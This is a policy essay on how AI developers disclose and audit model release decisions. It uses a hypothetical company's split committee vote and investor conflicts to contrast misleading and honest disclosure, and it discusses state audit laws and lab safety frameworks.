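> A seven-member committee reviews every major release. Most of its members have no connection to any investor. The committee has the power to delay a launch, and it considered L-4 carefully before we made the model available.

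Every sentence is accurate, but a reader would probably conclude that an independent majority had approved L-4, when that majority had tried to stop the launch. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply, depending on what the four were worried about.

A sound disclosure of the same decision could take less than a page:

> L-4, version 4.0, went on sale on 10 March 2027. Our seven-member Release Committee met on 3 March. A launch goes ahead unless at least five members vote to delay it. Four voted to delay L-4 and three voted to proceed. The three who voted to proceed have ties to Halden, which owns 12% of Larkspur and sells L-4 on its platform. Marta Kowal is a Halden vice-president. Dev Raman is Halden's nominee on our board. Tom Birch, our head of sales, owns Halden shares worth between $1 million and $10 million. The other four members have no ties to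 Halden. Our rules did not require anyone to step aside. The four who voted to delay wanted two more weeks of cybersecurity tests, while the other three thought the existing tests were sufficient. Our chief executive, Ines Falk, could have delayed the launch on her own authority but accepted the remaining risk. She has no ties to Halden and owns Larkspur options worth between $10 million and $100 million. Our board can withdraw L-4 by a majority vote and has not done so. Between March 2026 and March 2027 the committee considered six launches, including L-4, and delayed one by 11 days. It refused none, and nobody reversed its decisions. Ines Falk vouches for this statement, dated 10 March 2027.

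The second version makes Larkspur look much worse, which is the main argument for making disclosure compulsory. A company that published it voluntarily would look worse than competitors that published the first version. If every large developer had to complete the same fields, Larkspur would have a reason to change the voting rule before having to describe it publicly.

The members might settle the matter privately beforehand and hold a unanimous vote for the record. The statement would then misrepresent how the decision was made, even though it described the meeting accurately. Larkspur could reduce this risk by also disclosing any launch date it had promised to Halden, but outsiders don't have access to the messages and contracts needed to check for private agreements.

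### What an outside reader can check

Some checks need only public documents. If the developer or the investor is publicly listed, its filings may confirm who works for whom and how many shares a director owns. The developer's website and model documentation give release dates. If the committee met on 3 March but customers had access to an "experimental" version in February, the committee approved the release after it had begun.

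The counts are also worth checking. Larkspur says its committee considered six launches in a year. If its website shows nine new models over the same period, three either fell outside the committee's remit or bypassed it, and Larkspur should be able to explain which.

A reader can also ask outside evaluators when they finished and what they had access to. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had completed their safety tests of its flagship model only after it was in broad use inside the company. A disclosure that outside experts "tested the model before release" would be correct but would omit the earlier internal use. It also matters which version the evaluators tested. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the summary in the model card did not mention these changes.

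Outsiders usually cannot check the votes, the reasons for dissent or the recusals, so an auditor needs to read the minutes and interview the members.

### Whether audits reach the decision

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must have demonstrated competence and follow generally accepted auditing standards. That section covers the developer's safety framework and has the same clauses on deployment decisions and internal governance as California's law.

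An auditor can therefore check decision authority only as far as the framework describes it. If Larkspur writes in its framework that a seven-member committee reviews each launch, an auditor can ask for the minutes and find out whether the committee met. If Larkspur writes only that it "considers relevant risks before deployment", the auditor has very little to test. In either case, the provisions on deployment decisions and internal governance don't cover members' ties to investors, so an auditor could approve Larkspur's process without noticing that Halden employed one of the people in it.

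A developer can widen the audit by adding the template's fields to its framework, which makes them commitments the auditor can check. A prosecutor could also use any broken commitments against the company, so few developers are likely to add the fields unless a regulator or a large customer insists.

The voluntary audits in the frameworks are narrower. Anthropic has promised that an outside reviewer will check about once a year whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover whether the decisions were good, but it could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer approved each release. OpenAI's framework provides for independent audits of security controls. The Future of Life Institute found no audit function described in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

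An auditor who examines only some release decisions may miss an exception. If Larkspur made 12 release decisions in a year and one bypassed the committee, an auditor who picked three at random would have a 25% chance of finding it. Developers make few enough major releases that an auditor can usually examine them all.

California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for AI auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and for the public to report misconduct. Anyone citing enrolment as a safeguard should first confirm that the registry is operating and that the auditor is on it. A registry helps a reader identify the auditor, but it doesn't determine what the auditor examines. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't require an independent audit of a developer's framework, so a registered auditor might never examine a release decision.

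The auditor can also have ties to the developer or its investors. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The disclosure should give the auditor's fee, any other work it does for the developer or its investors, and how long it has held the job. It should also attach the part of the engagement letter that defines the audit's scope. If the scope doesn't include release decisions, the audit is not evidence about who made them.
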